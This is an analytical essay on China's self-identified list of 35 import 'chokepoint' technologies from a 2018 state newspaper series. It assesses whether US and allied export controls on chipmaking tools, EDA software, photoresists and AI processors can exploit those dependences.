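# Targeting Export Controls at China's Self-Identified Technology Chokepoints

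## The Chinese list of 35 technologies and the 2022 CSET report

Between April and July 2018, *Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, published 35 articles on technologies that China imported because Chinese firms could not make them well enough or in large enough quantities. The Chinese term for such a technology is 卡脖子 (*qia bozi*), which describes a grip on the neck. It is usually translated as "chokepoint", meaning a technology that China buys from a few foreign suppliers and could not soon replace. Ben Murphy, who led translation at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarised and analysed the series in a 2022 report. Some American writers have since treated the list as a guide to leverage. They reason that Chinese experts have identified where a loss of supply would hurt, so a government that wants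 to slow China's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) could withhold those technologies.

Governments usually withhold them through export controls, rules that forbid sending listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or users, or require a government licence to do so. American controls cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and can depend on the destination, the buyer or the purpose, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022). In April 2018 the US Commerce Department used these powers against ZTE, a partly state-owned Chinese firm that the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies* (2022) ranks among the four major makers of telecommunications network equipment. The department's "denial order" barred ZTE from buying American components for seven years as punishment for breaching sanctions on Iran, PubKGroup's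 *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* reported. China Banking News judged that the order had severely undermined the company's viability. The White House lifted the ban after ZTE agreed to pay US$1.4 billion and restructure its management. By then Chinese officials and journalists had seen a national champion nearly ruined because it could not buy foreign chips.

### The 2018 series

*Science and Technology Daily* is a weekday paper published under the auspices of China's Ministry of Science and Technology. Its series opened on April 19, 2018 with an article on photolithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. The next day, reporters wrote that ZTE relied completely on imports for its high-speed optical and electronic chips. The last article, on scanning electron microscopes, came out on July 3. Most of the articles began on the front page. Reporters explained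 what each technology did, usually named the foreign firms that sold it, described how far Chinese products lagged, and quoted engineers, academics or managers on the reasons. The opening article, typical in its detail, reported that the best Chinese photolithography machine on show at a state exhibition worked to a precision of 90 nanometres, while foreign machines had reached a dozen or so.

The editor-in-chief, Liu Yadong, intended the series for Chinese readers, not foreign governments, and wanted to deflate boasting at home. The China Media Project's *This Week in China's Media* reports that on June 21, at a Beijing event called "Where Are Our Bottlenecks?", he attacked the propaganda about China's "new four great inventions" (high-speed rail, electronic payments, bike sharing and online shopping). None of the four had originated in China. Liu said that people who hyped such achievements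 had fooled the leadership, the public and even themselves. The South China Morning Post's *China must stop fooling itself it is a world leader* counted 29 technologies in the series by then, and noted that it had begun while a triumphal documentary, *Amazing China*, was filling cinemas. Liu said that the public needed to hear about the areas where China was "not amazing". The speech set off a fierce argument between what China Policy's *Don't believe the hype* calls patriots and rationalists, though even the nationalist *Global Times* praised it. The China Project's *China should stop exaggerating its technological advancements, says state-owned newspaper editor* (2018) quotes him as saying that the country's progress deserved recognition but that seeing the gap mattered more.

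In September 2020, President Xi Jinping told scientists that China relied on imports for some critical devices, components and raw materials. That month, China's Ministry of Education posted a summary of the series on its website, with about a paragraph on each article. CSET translated the summary as *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021), and changed "stranglehold" to "chokepoint" in Murphy's report the next year. The two English versions differ on item 13. The ministry's heading is "core industrial software", with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design and check chips, as the example. The list in Murphy's report has only EDA software.

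The table below groups all 35 items by the fields Murphy used. The numbers follow the order of publication in CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints*, and the leading suppliers' home countries are in brackets.

| Field | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Electronics and software | 1 photolithography machines (Netherlands, Japan); 2 microchips (US, UK); 3 operating systems (US); 6 vacuum evaporators for displays (Japan); 7 high-end radio-frequency components (US); 12 high-end capacitors and resistors (Japan, Taiwan); 13 EDA software (US, Germany); 14 indium tin oxide targets for displays (Japan, South Korea, US); 21 high-end photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in photolithography (Japan); 25 microspheres (Japan); 34 database management systems (US) |
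| Aerospace | 4 aircraft engine nacelles (US, France); 11 airworthiness standards (regulators in the US and Europe); 16 aviation-grade steel (US, Japan, Europe); 20 aviation design software (France, US); 32 epoxy for high-end carbon fibre (Japan, US); 33 high-strength stainless steel for rocket engines (none named) |
| Advanced manufacturing | 5 touch sensors for robots (Japan, US); 15 core algorithms for robots (Japan, Switzerland/Sweden, Germany); 18 high-end bearing steel (US, Sweden); 19 high-pressure piston pumps (US, Germany, Japan); 31 ultra-precision polishing (US, Japan) |
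| Biology and medicine | 8 primers and reagents for iCLIP, a method of mapping where RNA meets proteins (US); 23 transmission electron microscopes (Japan, US); 30 components for medical imaging (Netherlands, Germany, US); 35 scanning electron microscopes (US, Japan, Germany, Czechia) |
| Vehicles | 10 LiDAR, or laser ranging sensors (US, Germany); 22 high-pressure fuel injection for diesel engines (Germany, US, Japan); 27 key materials for fuel cells (Japan); 29 lithium battery separators (US, Japan) |
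| Infrastructure | 9 heavy-duty gas turbines (US, Japan, Germany, Italy); 17 milling cutters for rail maintenance (Austria, Germany); 24 main bearings for tunnel boring machines (Germany, Sweden) |
| Underwater | 26 underwater connectors (US, Germany); 28 high-end power sources for underwater welding (Europe) |

Twenty-four of the 35 items have an American supplier or regulator listed, and 18 have a Japanese supplier. For ten items, all the listed suppliers are outside the United States. These items include photolithography machines and photoresists, both of which are needed to make advanced chips.

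### Murphy's report and its findings

Murphy's report, *Chokepoints: China's Self-Identified Strategic Technology Import Dependencies*, covers a series that had gone largely unnoticed outside the Chinese-speaking world. Chinese policymakers often complain in official documents that others control the country's "key and core technologies", but rarely specify which technologies or who controls them. The series specified both. *The semi-secret list of techs*, an article on the technology news site *The Register*, called the series a rare admission of vulnerability.

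Most of the evidence is in an appendix, *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*, which has one row for each article. Its columns list the field of use, the leading foreign providers, any Chinese developers, the experts quoted, China's difficulties and its efforts to catch up. The summaries distinguish the newspaper's assertions from those of its interviewees, and CSET's additions are in square brackets. In the first row, for example, the general manager of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the Chinese developer of photolithography machines, recalls an engineer from ASML, the Dutch market leader, telling him that he could not copy ASML's machines even with the blueprints. The cell for China's difficulties with LiDAR contains a passage about force sensors for robots, evidently pasted from another row by mistake.

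One of the four findings at the front of CSET's report is that the most acute chokepoints, especially high-end electronic components and special steel alloys, are technologies dominated by one or a few companies in the United States or other like-minded democracies. Canon Tokki of Japan, which makes the evaporators that deposit light-emitting layers on high-end displays, built at most a dozen or so a year at over $100 million each. Three firms worldwide made transmission electron microscopes, and four made main bearings for tunnelling machines.

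Murphy expected some of his findings about the Chinese side to surprise American readers. Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, often put their brands and profits ahead of Beijing's industrial policy, and buy foreign parts because they doubt the domestic ones. An oil company told one interviewee that Chinese firms would not dare to use a Chinese underwater connector, since a failure would cost too much. Banks and electric utilities would not consider Chinese database software. Some robotics companies preferred second-hand foreign robots, even with a hefty "restart fee", to new domestic ones.

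Breakthroughs at Chinese universities and institutes also don't reliably become products. State institutes had worked on aircraft design software since the 1980s, yet the newspaper found no Chinese package in use on the market. Only the unit that wrote a program could understand it, and nobody improved the interface. The reporters described a similar problem with fuel cells. Some laboratory results matched international standards, but no factory line existed to produce the materials in batches.

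Still, the newspaper said China was making progress in replacing foreign goods with domestic ones through its own research, reverse engineering and corporate acquisitions. Baosteel had introduced its own version of the American steel used in landing gear. A Suzhou company had found a new way to grow microspheres of uniform size, ending what its chairman called a Japanese monopoly. Neusoft, a maker of medical scanners, had bought a foreign competitor, though the reporter doubted that an acquisition could bring the core technology to China.

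The findings about buyers and laboratories complicate any plan to exploit the list. If a bank or an oil company avoids Chinese products because it can buy better foreign ones, part of the dependence is a commercial choice that an embargo would remove. Li Guojie, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, raised this issue about chips in 2018, asking how domestic ones could keep improving if nobody used them.

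### From description to policy

Murphy's introduction and key findings do not recommend imposing, tightening or relaxing export controls. CSET presents the work as a summary of the newspaper series and an analysis of how Chinese observers see China's technological dependence and its causes. Murphy reports that the newspaper's writers speculated about what would happen if named suppliers stopped selling to China, and thought this could have both good and bad effects on the country in the short and long term.

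The appendix supports his claim. The reporters expected that losing foreign design software would paralyse the aviation industry, and that an embargo on connectors would halt work on China's seafloor observation network. Xia Gang, chief engineer at an information security institute, worried about a short ban on EDA software, because Chinese users would pirate the foreign programs until it ended instead of adopting domestic ones. He thought an embargo lasting decades would force China to become self-reliant. Hu Weiwu, who was responsible for China's Loongson processors, thought the country could have coped with the ZTE ban if it had come in 2023. A US official could read these remarks as an argument either for or against cutting off supply.

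Other people, some of them at CSET, offered policy advice. Andre Barbe and Will Hunt wrote a separate CSET brief, *Preserving the Chokepoints*, on the machines used to manufacture chips. According to The Register, they argued that keeping China reliant on democracies for chipmaking technology is a sound aim, but that sanctions may be defeating it by pushing more of the industry offshore. They suggested that Congress consider tax credits for American equipment makers. In 2022 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, a witness proposed a government task force on supply-chain chokepoints and a system of export controls with objectives beyond nonproliferation.

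Defense One (2024), an American defence news site, counted eight of the 35 items as relevant to designing and making advanced chips, and asked what influence this gave the United States and its allies. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, or FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argued more broadly that well-aimed controls delay and degrade China's ability to train and field frontier AI. The chokepoints it identified were chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and the know-how behind models. Only chips have their own entry on the 2018 list, and that entry gives the leading suppliers as Intel and Arm, which are known for general-purpose processors. The newspaper that published the list was writing about Chinese industry as a whole, several years before anyone in Washington designed controls around the training of large AI models.

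### Other Chinese measures of dependence

*Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* (Naughton, Xiao and Xu, 2024) judges the 2018 series to be the most complete and concrete public list of its kind. It also finds clear evidence that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the science ministry have internal lists, which officials keep revising. Bai Chunli, then head of the academy, disclosed in 2020 that it had such a list. A few of its items, including lithography and high-quality steel for bearings, were also on the newspaper's list. A foreign government that plans from the newspaper's list is therefore using an older list than the one Chinese planners use.

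Official figures published in the same period also show China's dependence on imports, but in less detail. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology surveyed 30 of China's biggest conglomerates on 130 core components and materials, and the state-run China News Service reported the results in 2018. The companies imported 95 percent of the central processors and related chips for their computers and servers, the South China Morning Post reported, and about a third of the key materials were not available in China. China Economic Review's *China still depends on foreign semiconductors, warns government tech minister* reports a speech in which Xin Guobin, a deputy head of the ministry, gave the same 95 percent for high-end chips, so the two figures may well come from the same survey. In December 2019, Li Yizhong, a former head of the ministry, put self-sufficiency in key manufacturing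 components and materials at one third, according to China Banking News' *China's Self-sufficiency Rate for Core Manufacturing Technology Just 1/3*.

Beijing also paid scholars to work out how to identify chokepoints. *Chokepoint Consortium* (Laha, 2023) describes an emergency grant from China's main science funding body in April 2019, which gave the lead project 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) and a year to finish. One of the researchers proposed combining patent data with structured surveys of experts, a more systematic method than a newsroom's. Caixin Global's *China's US Import Dependence Is Narrowing Unevenly* (2026) uses a newer measure based on trade statistics, and counts 158 categories of goods in which China is still more than 30 percent dependent on the United States. However, a high import share shows who sells to China now and doesn't show whether anyone else could.

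### The argument for targeting

The case for aiming export controls at the chokepoints that Chinese writers have identified rests on five premises.

1. **The list reports real dependence.** The newspaper's reporters and experts must have been right that China could not do without these imports, and their account must still hold when a government acts on it.

2. **The items matter to the capability that the government wants to limit.** If the target is advanced AI, a shortage of landing-gear steel or diesel injection systems achieves nothing. Murphy's appendix places three items squarely under microchips and gives chips or semiconductors among the uses of four more.

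3. **The supply can be closed.** Every country with a capable supplier has to take part, or Washington has to find a way to compel its firms. Otherwise they will fill the orders that American companies turn down.

4. **Substitution takes longer than the policy needs.** The required delay depends on the purpose. A few years might be enough to protect a lead in AI and far too little to keep China dependent for good.

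5. **The gain exceeds the cost.** The cost includes lost sales, strain with allies and retaliation, for which China has means of its own. The Star's *China team drafts 'comprehensive' sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers have drawn up a list of 63 technology sectors for sanctions against the United States and its allies.

Only the premise about the list depends on the newspaper. A government could find chokepoints through its own trade data and engineers, and this would not affect whether the other four premises hold. The Chinese account adds testimony from the buyers' side about why the dependence exists. Foreign analysts find such testimony hard to get, and it bears most directly on how long the dependence would last under an embargo.

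## What counts as a chokepoint, and how far the list can be trusted

The 35 items include a machine that a single Japanese company builds and a set of safety rules that anyone can read. Both were holding Chinese firms back in 2018, but a foreign government could withhold only the machine. For a cut-off to give that government real leverage, a technology has to meet four conditions:

- Only one or a handful of firms sell it, all of them outside China.
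- Buyers have no near substitute, such as an older model or another design that does the job tolerably.
- Replacing it takes years, even for a country willing to spend heavily.
- Losing it does serious harm downstream, in the industries that use it.

A large import share doesn't establish any of these. An article from Peking University describes a study of customs records for about 5,000 kinds of product. It counts an input as a "key import" if Chinese firms cannot yet supply it, or if foreign producers have a marked advantage in cost, scale or quality. Both photolithography machines and soybeans meet that definition, though many countries grow soybeans.

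Small purchases can matter more than large ones. *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*, the appendix to Murphy's report, puts the main bearing at 5 percent of the cost of a tunnel boring machine, but a bearing that fails underground is extremely difficult or impossible to repair on the spot. Heavy-duty gas turbines made up only 3 percent of China's generating capacity, yet the newspaper considered no chokepoint worse, because all four foreign makers refused to transfer the design.

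A technological lead is different from a chokepoint, since a rival can often get by with the second-best product. *Critical Conditions*, a Hoover Institution essay (Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki 2026), distinguishes monopoly power, which lets a state coerce others by cutting or flooding supply, from technological leadership, which lets it set standards and choose whom to share with. The essay adds that a good is not critical just because one country dominates its production. China produces at least 95 percent of the world's raw gallium, a metal used in military radar, and banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024. Prices rose by 150 percent or more, but the essay finds no public evidence that American defence production stopped. Buyers drew on private stocks, Japanese output and shipments through other countries.

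### Two critiques of the idea

Ansgar Baums, a fellow of the German Marshall Fund, argues in *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (Stimson Center, 2024) that policymakers adopted the chokepoint idea without testing it and that the term has no clear definition. He points to two Stanford academics who use "choke point" and "leading position" interchangeably. Stating the conditions separately addresses this problem. He also reports that chip industry managers don't believe chokepoints last, because there is always more than one way to solve an engineering problem. They may be right, but export controls cost their companies sales, and Bromley and colleagues warn that firms seeking access to foreign markets understate how critical their products are.

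In *Rethinking Export Controls*, a 2024 Wilson Center paper, Mark Dallas warns of "mirage" chokepoints. Even when American firms hold nearly the whole market for a product, Washington may gain little by withholding it if the target can reach the same end another way. Huawei, for example, might redesign its 5G base stations to use older 28-nanometre chips instead of 14-nanometre ones.

Dallas also compares two Chinese companies that lost access to products in which American firms had similar, very high market shares. Huawei needed American chip-design software and foreign factories, and its revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, lost access to advanced American machines, yet its quarterly revenue more than doubled, from 5.8 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2019 to 13 billion in the same quarter of 2022. SMIC could keep running the machines it already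 had, whereas a supplier can end a software licence overnight. SMIC also gained orders from Chinese customers who could no longer buy abroad.

The comparison is loose, because state money and a worldwide chip shortage also raised SMIC's sales, and revenue is a poor measure of how advanced its chips were. Dallas himself expects SMIC to do worse than Huawei in the long run. Still, anyone looking only at market shares would have expected the two companies to suffer about equally.

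He does accept that some chokepoints are real. His example is Google's Android, which falls under operating systems on the 2018 list. By 2014 China had shut out nearly all of Google's other products, but Android still ran on 78 percent of the country's mobile devices years later. When Huawei released its own operating system in 2021, software engineers found that it was Android with a few labels changed. App makers stay with Android because of its users, who stay because of the apps.

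### Five items against the four conditions

Canon Tokki's display evaporators come closest to meeting all four criteria. Canon Tokki is the only supplier, and it builds so few high-end machines that even a customer who can pay may not get one. The newspaper reported that BOE, a Chinese display maker, mass-produced flexible screens early only because it had managed to buy an evaporator. An investor told the reporters that Chinese developers had built trial versions of production equipment, but that a manufacturer also has to perfect the rest of the production line. The evaporators are weakest on the harm criterion, because cutting off supply would hurt makers of high-end screens and hardly anyone else.

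Japan's advantage in capacitors, small components that store electric charge, looks more like a technological lead. Japanese firms stacked 1,000 layers in a ceramic capacitor, while Chinese firms stacked 300. Japanese batches were also more consistent, which phone makers need for features such as charging speed. But Wu Yeqing, an electrical engineer, said Chinese capacitors and resistors already met the country's military requirements. A government trying to restrain China's armed forces would gain little by withholding Japanese capacitors.

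Few firms supply underwater connectors, and China has no usable substitute for the type that engineers plug together under water. Teledyne ODI, an American firm, made almost all the connectors of this type in seafloor observation networks, and German firms had a larger share in offshore oil and gas. A Chinese prototype was damaged in trials and never reached mass production. China would probably be slow to replace foreign connectors because the oil companies refuse to use domestic ones.

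Whether database software is a chokepoint depends on the user. A bank that keeps its records in Oracle's system faces high migration costs and is wary of moving even to good, free open-source programs. A Chinese internet start-up has no old system to move. According to Luo Xiguang, a database specialist at IBM, it would probably choose a domestic cloud service with a database built from open-source code. A ban would therefore hurt established institutions most.

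Airworthiness standards are rules, not goods. China issued its own standard for aircraft engines in 2009, and the newspaper considered it as safe as the American equivalent. But China lacked recognition from American and European regulators, whose rules draw on decades of experience with engines in service. Those regulators can keep Chinese engines out of their airspace without any export control, by declining to recognise China's certificates, but this would not stop the engines from flying in China.

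### Why the dependence exists

The cause of a dependence affects how long it would last after a cut-off, and many items have several causes. Tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot get from blueprints or patents, is probably the hardest to replace. Liu Bo, chief scientist at a Beijing rail-maintenance company, knew which metals went into foreign milling cutters but not the proportions or how to combine them. When Chinese researchers hoping to build electron microscopes asked why FEI, a leading maker, had no patents they could consult, they were told that many of its production processes were closely held recipes. A ban takes away the chance to learn such things from foreign machines and staff. Even with full cooperation, Boeing and its Japanese supplier Toray needed almost 30 years to fit Toray's carbon fibre to Boeing's aircraft.

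The chokepoint can be a material or machine needed to make a product. The Suzhou company that found a new way to grow microspheres still had to use foreign raw materials, and Chinese reaction vessels left too much iron in the product. China mines the best indium and tin for display coatings and exports them to Japan, but its manufacturers were paying $1.5 million each for Japanese furnaces to make the finished targets. A ban on the end product alone would shield such firms from foreign competition, while a ban that also covered their inputs could stop them from making it.

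An embargo may weaken patents more directly than any other barrier. Meng Xiaocong, an executive at the diesel engine maker Yuchai, said that foreign manufacturers had patented most of the key points in fuel injection. But a patent publishes the method it protects, and a government whose companies can no longer buy the product has little reason to enforce the foreign owner's rights at home. Chinese exports that used the method would still infringe the owner's patents abroad.

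Where a chokepoint exists because buyers distrust Chinese products, a ban may give domestic makers the customers they lacked. The Stimson Center article quotes a Chinese technology blogger, Boss Dai, who wrote that SMIC and even Huawei had paid little attention to struggling Chinese suppliers because they could buy more mature and cost-effective foreign products. American controls then gave those suppliers an opening. But the distrust was often justified. Chinese high-pressure piston pumps ran for under 2,000 hours on average before failing, compared with more than 8,000 for foreign ones. After a ban, buyers would have to tolerate such failures while the makers improved, which would be harder for an offshore oil company than for a maker of farm machinery.

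Distrust also deprives domestic makers of users' feedback. The chairman of Luoyang Bearing Research Institute said that data from Chinese tunnelling machines were so scarce that designers had to estimate the loads. Chinese EDA software also had too few users. A ban can remedy this, but only slowly, because users have to encounter faults before anyone can fix them. A ban would also end the price-cutting that the newspaper blamed for weakening Chinese firms. Prices for indium tin oxide targets had fallen 90 percent from their peak, and more than 20 domestic producers had suffered heavy losses.

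### The ballpoint pen

China can still depend on imports after a domestic product succeeds. Force Distance Times' *Why China still can’t make ballpoint pens* calls the question in its title a "classic" one in Chinese manufacturing. China Daily reported that China already made and exported the tungsten carbide ball in the pen's tip. For the rest of the tip, Chinese pen makers imported more than 1,000 tons of special steel a year at about $17,000 a ton, while producing 38 billion pens.

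The science ministry launched a research project on pen materials in 2011. In September 2016 TISCO, a state-owned steelmaker, announced its first successful batch of steel wire for pen tips and said that a test pen had written for 800 metres without a break. Xinhua (2017) reported that Beifa, one of the largest pen makers, had ordered some and expected to replace imported materials completely within two years.

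It didn't happen. Force Distance Times, a newsletter on industrial competition, later put China's dependence on imports at 80 percent, though it describes the imported part as the ball. Pen makers were reluctant to use the domestic tips, which didn't work well with their Swiss machine tools or their Japanese and German ink. The news site Huanqiu reports that pen makers had adopted the Swiss machines, which combined more than 20 production steps, to meet export demand, and that the machines needed Japanese steel and the tips needed ink to match. Steel mills had little reason to set up a production line for a market worth not much more than $17 million a year, according to China Daily's figures.

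The newsletter quotes Lin Xueping, a Chinese industry expert, whose book *Supply Chain Attack and Defense* argues that chokepoints lie where several supply chains cross, and that "it is far from enough to just list" them. His argument applies to foreign governments as much as to Beijing. A Chinese announcement that a listed product now has a domestic version does not prove that buyers can do without the foreign one, and the most useful item to withhold may be one that was never listed, such as the Japanese furnaces.

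### The list as evidence

The series is good evidence that particular Chinese buyers depended on particular foreign sellers in 2018. The Wire China's *What China Needs* calls it "unusually candid", if slightly dated. A newspaper under the science ministry had little reason to invent embarrassing claims, such as that the "vast majority" of Chinese tanks and armoured vehicles used imported pumps. Its reporters also gave prices, failure rates and company names, which outsiders can check.

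The articles are less reliable on how severe each dependence was. In at least eight of the 35, the reporters or their interviewees called for government purchases, subsidies or other state support. Chen Qunli, vice president of a pump manufacturer, said that imports made up over 90 percent of the Chinese market for the highest-pressure piston pumps. He wanted "policy support" so that his company's products could replace those imports. Seven of the articles quote only one expert, and in two of them, on photolithography machines and microspheres, that expert ran the Chinese company developing the product.

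People with ties to foreign suppliers had an interest too. The specialist who explained why customers stay with foreign databases worked for IBM, and the one who described how hard electron microscopes are to copy provided technical support for FEI's owner, Thermo Fisher. Bromley and colleagues consider the most vocal sources on such questions the most biased, because companies that want subsidies or protection exaggerate how critical their products are. Most of the interests in the series would lead people to overstate the dependence, although a manager might also oversell his own firm's progress.

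The newspaper was also generous in what it counted as a chokepoint. Force Distance Times reports that some Chinese industry experts think the chokepoint idea encourages overdiagnosis. The entry on iCLIP reagents looks like a case of this, since its main example is a laboratory that had to buy primers abroad for an experiment that journal reviewers had requested. Other entries are out of date. The series put China's smallest chips at 28 nanometres, but by 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC.

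Trade data would help check claims that the interviewees stood to gain from. Customs records show how many countries sell a product to China, and whether China's purchases are falling or the price has jumped. The Peking University study found that the number of Chinese export products exposed to foreign supply shocks fell from 3,129 in 2002–2006 to 2,811 in 2012–2016, before the newspaper series began. But customs categories are too broad to separate a 1,000-layer capacitor from a 300-layer one, and they don't cover downloaded software or safety certificates. Company market shares would identify a sole supplier such as Canon Tokki, but not what its customers would do if it stopped selling. To judge that, Bromley and colleagues would look first at past cut-offs, because they think how a target actually adapted is stronger evidence than any projection.

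## Which chokepoints matter for chips and AI, and whether supply can be closed

Few of the 35 technologies have any bearing on AI. Defense One's *China's chip chokepoints* links eight of them to advanced chips but describes only design software, polishing, photoresists and photolithography. The uses given in *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies* add microchips, microspheres and scanning electron microscopes. High-end radio-frequency components may be the eighth, since their key part is a power amplifier chip, but they go into mobile phones and would do little to help train an AI model.

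### Where the items enter production

An AI processor has billions of transistors, too many to arrange by hand, so its designers depend on EDA software. The newspaper's 2018 article said Chinese programs were "not up to the task" for large digital circuits, which include AI processors. One expert in the article thought they worked about as well as American ones for analogue circuits. Defense One put the combined share of the Chinese market held by Synopsys, Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA at 90 percent in 2024.

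A chip starts as a silicon crystal, which a manufacturer slices into wafers. Zhang Sishen, who ran a chip development centre in Shaanxi, said China had to import 90 percent of the equipment for growing and cutting these crystals. The wafers then need polishing until they are smooth to within nanometres. American polishing machines sold to China cost over $1.5 million on average, and in June 2018 they were sold out until the end of 2019. A Chinese team had invented a polishing material that outperformed foreign ones in production tests. But Chinese engineers could not work out what American and Japanese polishing discs were made of, even after buying them.

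Next, the chip plant coats the wafer with photoresist. Four Japanese companies led this market, and the newspaper reported that China lacked their formulas and production methods. The chairman of one Chinese producer said the biggest problem was raw materials, some of which also came from Japan. According to Defense One, Japanese firms dominate the resists for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, used for the densest chips, and even South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers depend on them. However, China has no access to ASML's EUV machines, so losing EUV resists would do little harm to its chip plants at present. Losing the resists for the older machines they already run would hurt them much sooner.

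Photolithography comes next, and then the plant etches away material and deposits new layers, repeating the cycle many times. Engineers examine the results with scanning electron microscopes, which are probably the weakest chokepoint of the group. China spent over $100 million a year on them, but it bought from at least four countries, and Chinese makers already had 5 to 10 percent of the market. The only expert cited in the article saw "no insurmountable technological gulf".

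### The account of photolithography

A photolithography machine shines light through a patterned plate onto the photoresist. EUV machines make the finest patterns. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a longer wavelength. The best of these, immersion machines, have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

The 2018 article reported that ASML had a monopoly on the top-performing photolithography machines, although Nikon and Canon of Japan also made photolithography equipment. The reporter called the lenses the "heart" of the machine. ASML buys them from the German company ZEISS, which needed "decades, if not centuries" of manufacturing experience to reach such precision. The ASML engineer remarked that blueprints would not be enough, and CSET's translators explained this remark by pointing to the tacit knowledge involved. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment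 was obtaining more patents every year and investing in staff, but its head, He Rongming, said that training the necessary people required a vision spanning many decades.

According to Defense One, the most advanced machines have more than 100,000 parts. ASML relies on outside suppliers, so a Chinese competitor would have to match them as well as ASML. Germany could also close the supply at an earlier stage by withholding lenses. EUV photolithography comes close to meeting all four conditions for a chokepoint, but it has a partial substitute. SMIC reportedly made Huawei's 7-nanometre chip on an older ASML machine, though less efficiently.

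### What the list leaves out

The 2018 list has no entry for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large models, or for the software used with them. It also omits high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips packaged beside an accelerator to feed it data quickly. It doesn't include etching or deposition tools for chips, and the one deposition machine it lists, Canon Tokki's evaporator, makes displays. The "core algorithms" in item 15 are for controlling industrial robots, not training AI models.

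Some of the omitted technologies are now among China's tightest constraints. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that China had virtually no domestic supply of HBM. Most Chinese AI firms still relied on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. China also spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the main foreign toolmakers, including Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

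An analyst could find most of these dependences without reading Chinese newspapers. In the CSET brief *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Saif Khan (2021) traced chip production from design to packaging, looking for inputs that advanced chips require and that only the United States and its allies sell. He found them in chipmaking equipment, materials, EDA software and licences for ready-made parts of chip designs. He recommended denying export licences for EUV machines, the best immersion machines, photoresists and photomasks (the patterned plates used in photolithography). As a backup, he proposed restricting the software and design licences that Chinese chip designers use.

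Khan also looked at where Chinese subsidies went. Of an initial $12.7 billion, chip plants received 65 percent and chip designers 17 percent, while equipment and materials together got only 8 percent. He concluded that China would probably still need foreign tools even if its chip plants succeeded. The newspaper's interviews could not have shown this, because each expert spoke about one product.

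Khan and the newspaper both list photolithography, photoresists and EDA software. Their agreement strengthens the case for treating these as chokepoints, because Khan analyzed the structure of the industry while the newspaper drew on complaints from Chinese engineers. For AI, Khan's method is the better guide because it starts with the capability a government wants to limit and works back to the inputs it requires.

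### The controls since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced chips and the design software and equipment needed to make them. The department cited military AI, weapons design and surveillance as its reasons, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023). It did not cite Chinese lists of dependences as a justification. The overlap with the newspaper's items is not evidence that officials worked from them, since anyone studying chip production would identify photolithography as a chokepoint.

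The department's 2022 rule also went further than Khan had advised, restricting both the best chips and the means of making them. Khan wanted to keep China dependent on imported chips, so he would have allowed most sales for peaceful commercial use.

The Dutch and Japanese governments added controls on specific chipmaking tools in 2023 (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino 2026, *Throwing sand in the chips*). The table lists the main items alongside these rules and some earlier ones that still matter.

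| Item | Main supplier countries | Main rule | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV photolithography | Netherlands | Dutch block since 2019; US policy of refusing licences since 2022 | Closed to all of China |
| Immersion DUV photolithography | Netherlands, Japan | Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 | Partly open; a pending US bill would close it nationwide |
| Processors for AI (the list covers only general microchips) | US, Taiwan | US rule of October 2022, tightened in 2023 | Nvidia's Blackwell chips barred; its older H200 licensed case by case |
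| EDA software | US, Germany | US control of 2022 on the most advanced versions | Chinese designers still relied on Western programs in April 2026 |
| Photoresists | Japan | Japanese export licensing | The most advanced technology needed a licence in 2024 |
| Polishing equipment | US, Japan, Germany | US control of 2020 on the most advanced versions | Still controlled in 2024 |
| Scanning electron microscopes | US, Japan, Germany, Czechia | US controls of October 2022 on goods for advanced chip plants | Depends on the buyer |
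| Etching and deposition tools (not on the list) | US, Japan, Netherlands | US rule of October 2022; allied controls of 2023 | Many types still open to some Chinese plants |
| HBM (not on the list) | South Korea, US | US control added after October 2022 | Restricted |

Several of these controls cover only the most advanced products. The EDA restriction, for example, applies to software for 3-nanometre chips. China could not make even 5-nanometre chips at scale in April 2026, according to the House committee, so the restriction mainly affects Chinese designers who want a foreign plant to make their chips.

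China can get some AI processors because Washington chose to allow it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing export licences for the H200 by default and began reviewing each application, with caps on volume. The House committee cites reports that more than 400,000 of these chips could reach leading Chinese AI companies.

### How American rules apply to foreign goods

The list names no American supplier of photolithography machines, photoresists or microspheres, and an ordinary American export ban does not cover a machine that ASML builds in the Netherlands and ships to Shanghai. The Commerce Department addresses this gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment.

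The rule has two main tests. First, the good must be the direct product of specified American software or technology, or come from equipment that is itself such a product. The second test is where the good is going. The 2022 version covers certain chips, chipmaking tools and supercomputers bound for China, and a separate provision covers goods for 28 organisations on the Entity List, the department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. If a good meets both tests, the foreign seller needs an American licence, so a Taiwanese plant that uses American tools needs one to make a restricted AI chip for a Chinese customer.

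The rule applies only where American technology is involved, so it doesn't cover photoresist that a Japanese company makes with Japanese ingredients, know-how and equipment. A toolmaker can also redesign its products to avoid the rule. In their CSET brief, Barbe and Hunt warned that the rule can stop sales in the short run but gives companies a reason to remove American technology over time. They preferred a new agreement among the few countries that make chipmaking equipment.

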